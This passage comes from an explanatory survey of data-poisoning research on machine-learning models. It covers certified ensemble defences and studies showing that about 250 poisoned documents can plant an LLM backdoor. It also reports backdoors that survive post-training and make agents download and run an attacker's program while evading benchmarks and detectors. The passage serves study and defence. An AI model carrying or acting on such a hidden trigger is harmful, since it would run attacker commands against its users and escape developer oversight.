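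Constant factors can still matter a great deal, and recent work has improved them. The standard certificate assumes that one poisoned point is enough to control a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how much poison each model can withstand. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2, and changing any one model's vote takes at least 20 altered labels. An attacker must change at least three votes to reach even a tie, so the attack takes at least 60 altered labels, compared with three under the standard assumption. In some cases, splitting the training data into 10 parts with this calculation gave stronger guarantees than 1,000 parts without it. The paper also gives the first exact certificate for neural networks against altered labels that scales to common image datasets, but it applies to idealised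 networks of infinite width.

Splitting the data is especially harmful when labels are scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (November 2026) studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. On one citation dataset, dividing the labels into 100 parts reduced accuracy on clean data to just over 20%. A new method restored it to 70–80% in most cases, with better certificates. When the attacker can alter both labels and links, only about 10 parts are practical, and the ensemble has almost no certified accuracy against even one poisoned label or link.

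### Language models and 250 documents

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. They then turn the model into an assistant through post-training, which uses smaller and more carefully chosen datasets. Pretraining is the stage most exposed to outsiders because anyone can publish a web page.

Early experiments expressed the attacker's power as a share of the training text, which was 0.1% in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). A fixed share amounts to more text as training sets grow, which suggested that larger models would be harder to attack.

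In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The attack aimed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They counted it as a success if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, was more than 50 higher in text generated with the trigger than without it.

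The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The attack worked on the larger model even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

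The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%, when the planted behaviour was a switch from English to German. In fine-tuning, a form of post-training on example conversations, an attack that made a model comply with harmful requests also worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

These backdoors were simple and not very durable. Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes the behaviours in the pretraining experiments as low-stakes. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining attacks did not survive post-training. The experiments therefore do not show how much poison a lasting and harmful backdoor would need.

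A filter that searches the training text for the unwanted behaviour may also miss the attack. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz et al. (2026) taught models a secret response that never appeared in the training text, using poison that made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. The models' scores on standard benchmarks did not fall.

### Backdoors that survive clean post-training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a more harmful backdoor through the whole training process in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Clean post-training then turned the models into agents that carry out requests by issuing commands to a computer. This consisted of fine-tuning, then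 training on human preferences, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

The researchers used about 1,000 test prompts containing the trigger and sampled 32 responses to each. They counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if at least one of the 32 responses contained the command. The table gives the share of successful prompts after all post-training.

| Model size | Trigger is ordinary text in the user's request | Trigger is a rare string |
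|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The chance that a single response contains the command may be far lower than 92.7%. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a rate of about 8% per response would produce that figure. The rate would have to be higher if some prompts were more vulnerable than others, but it can't exceed 92.7%. Hu and colleagues justify this way of counting by arguing that an agent in use meets a trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success.

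Post-training did almost nothing to remove the strongest backdoor. Its success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. The models never issued the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line requests without the trigger, and they scored within one percentage point of a clean model on general benchmarks.

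In a series of single runs with the rare string and the largest model, lowering the poisoned share from 0.1% to 0.0005% reduced the attack's success rate from 20.0% to 1.4%. The smaller share still amounted to 2,500 documents, ten times as many as were enough for the gibberish attack. The required number evidently depends on the behaviour, the trigger and the training that follows. Hu and colleagues also used the same 100 billion tokens for every model size, so their results do not show whether the number stays constant as the training text grows. The success rate rose with model size in every configuration, but 4 billion parameters is small by current standards, and nobody has repeated the experiment at the scale of the leading models.

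### When the fraction shrinks and the damage does not

The error bounds of robust statistics shrink as the corrupted fraction ε gets smaller. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned share of tokens was 0.0000016. A bound of order √ε is about 0.0013 standard deviations before constants, which would be a negligible error for a mean. Mixing the same 250 documents into 20 times as much clean text would reduce the bound by a further factor of 4.5, but the experiments suggest that the backdoor would work just as well.

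The theorems and the experiments are consistent because the bounds apply to clean text, which almost never contains the trigger. The backdoor's effect on triggered text depends on whether the model was trained on enough examples to learn the association, and clean documents without the trigger do little to weaken it.

Ignoring every pattern that appears in only a few hundred documents would stop such attacks, but it would also make a language model much less useful, because many facts appear in no more documents than that. The same problem arises with genuine groups smaller than ε, but here the scale is far smaller.

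Partition-based certificates are stated as a number of poisoned examples, so they match the form of these attacks better, but they would require much smaller models. To withstand 250 inserted documents, an ensemble needs at least 500 models, even if they all agree. Splitting 260 billion tokens among 500 models gives each one 520 million. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the original.

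Generated text is harder to certify because a response consists of many predictions. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) treats each token as a separate classification, with the whole vocabulary as the classes, and applies the voting certificate to one token after another. A response is then guaranteed to stay the same only up to the first token whose voting margin is too narrow. The paper also derives a collective bound for many predictions at once, which is less pessimistic because the attacker has to use the same poisoned documents against all of them.

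### Defences tested in 2026

Clean post-training has removed some backdoors and left others intact. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, and clean preference training afterwards switched it off. Hu and colleagues found that the same kind of preference training reduced their backdoor's success rate by less than one percentage point. Their backdoor came from pretraining and triggered a specific command, and either difference might explain the contrast. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted cannot tell in advance whether clean post-training will remove it.

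In another defence, the defender plants a second backdoor and then trains the model to drop it. This may also remove the unknown backdoor if both rely on the same parts of the network. In tests on language-model agents, this erased more than half of the original backdoors, and a second round erased almost all the rest. The tests covered only particular attacks, and the defence has no certified guarantee.

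Detection has been less successful. In tests on agents that leaked confidential information when a trigger appeared, four models designed to screen for unsafe behaviour and one method that examines a network's weights all failed to catch the problem.

Hu and colleagues doubt that filtering the pretraining text can be enough, because a filter would have to find nearly every poisoned document. They recommend checking an agent's actions before it takes them, for example by running its commands in an isolated environment, limiting its permissions, or asking a person to approve risky steps. These checks do not depend on finding the poison or the trigger. They are better suited to a backdoor that requires the agent to issue a recognisable command than to one that makes a coding agent write subtly insecure software. Hu and colleagues did not measure how well the checks work.
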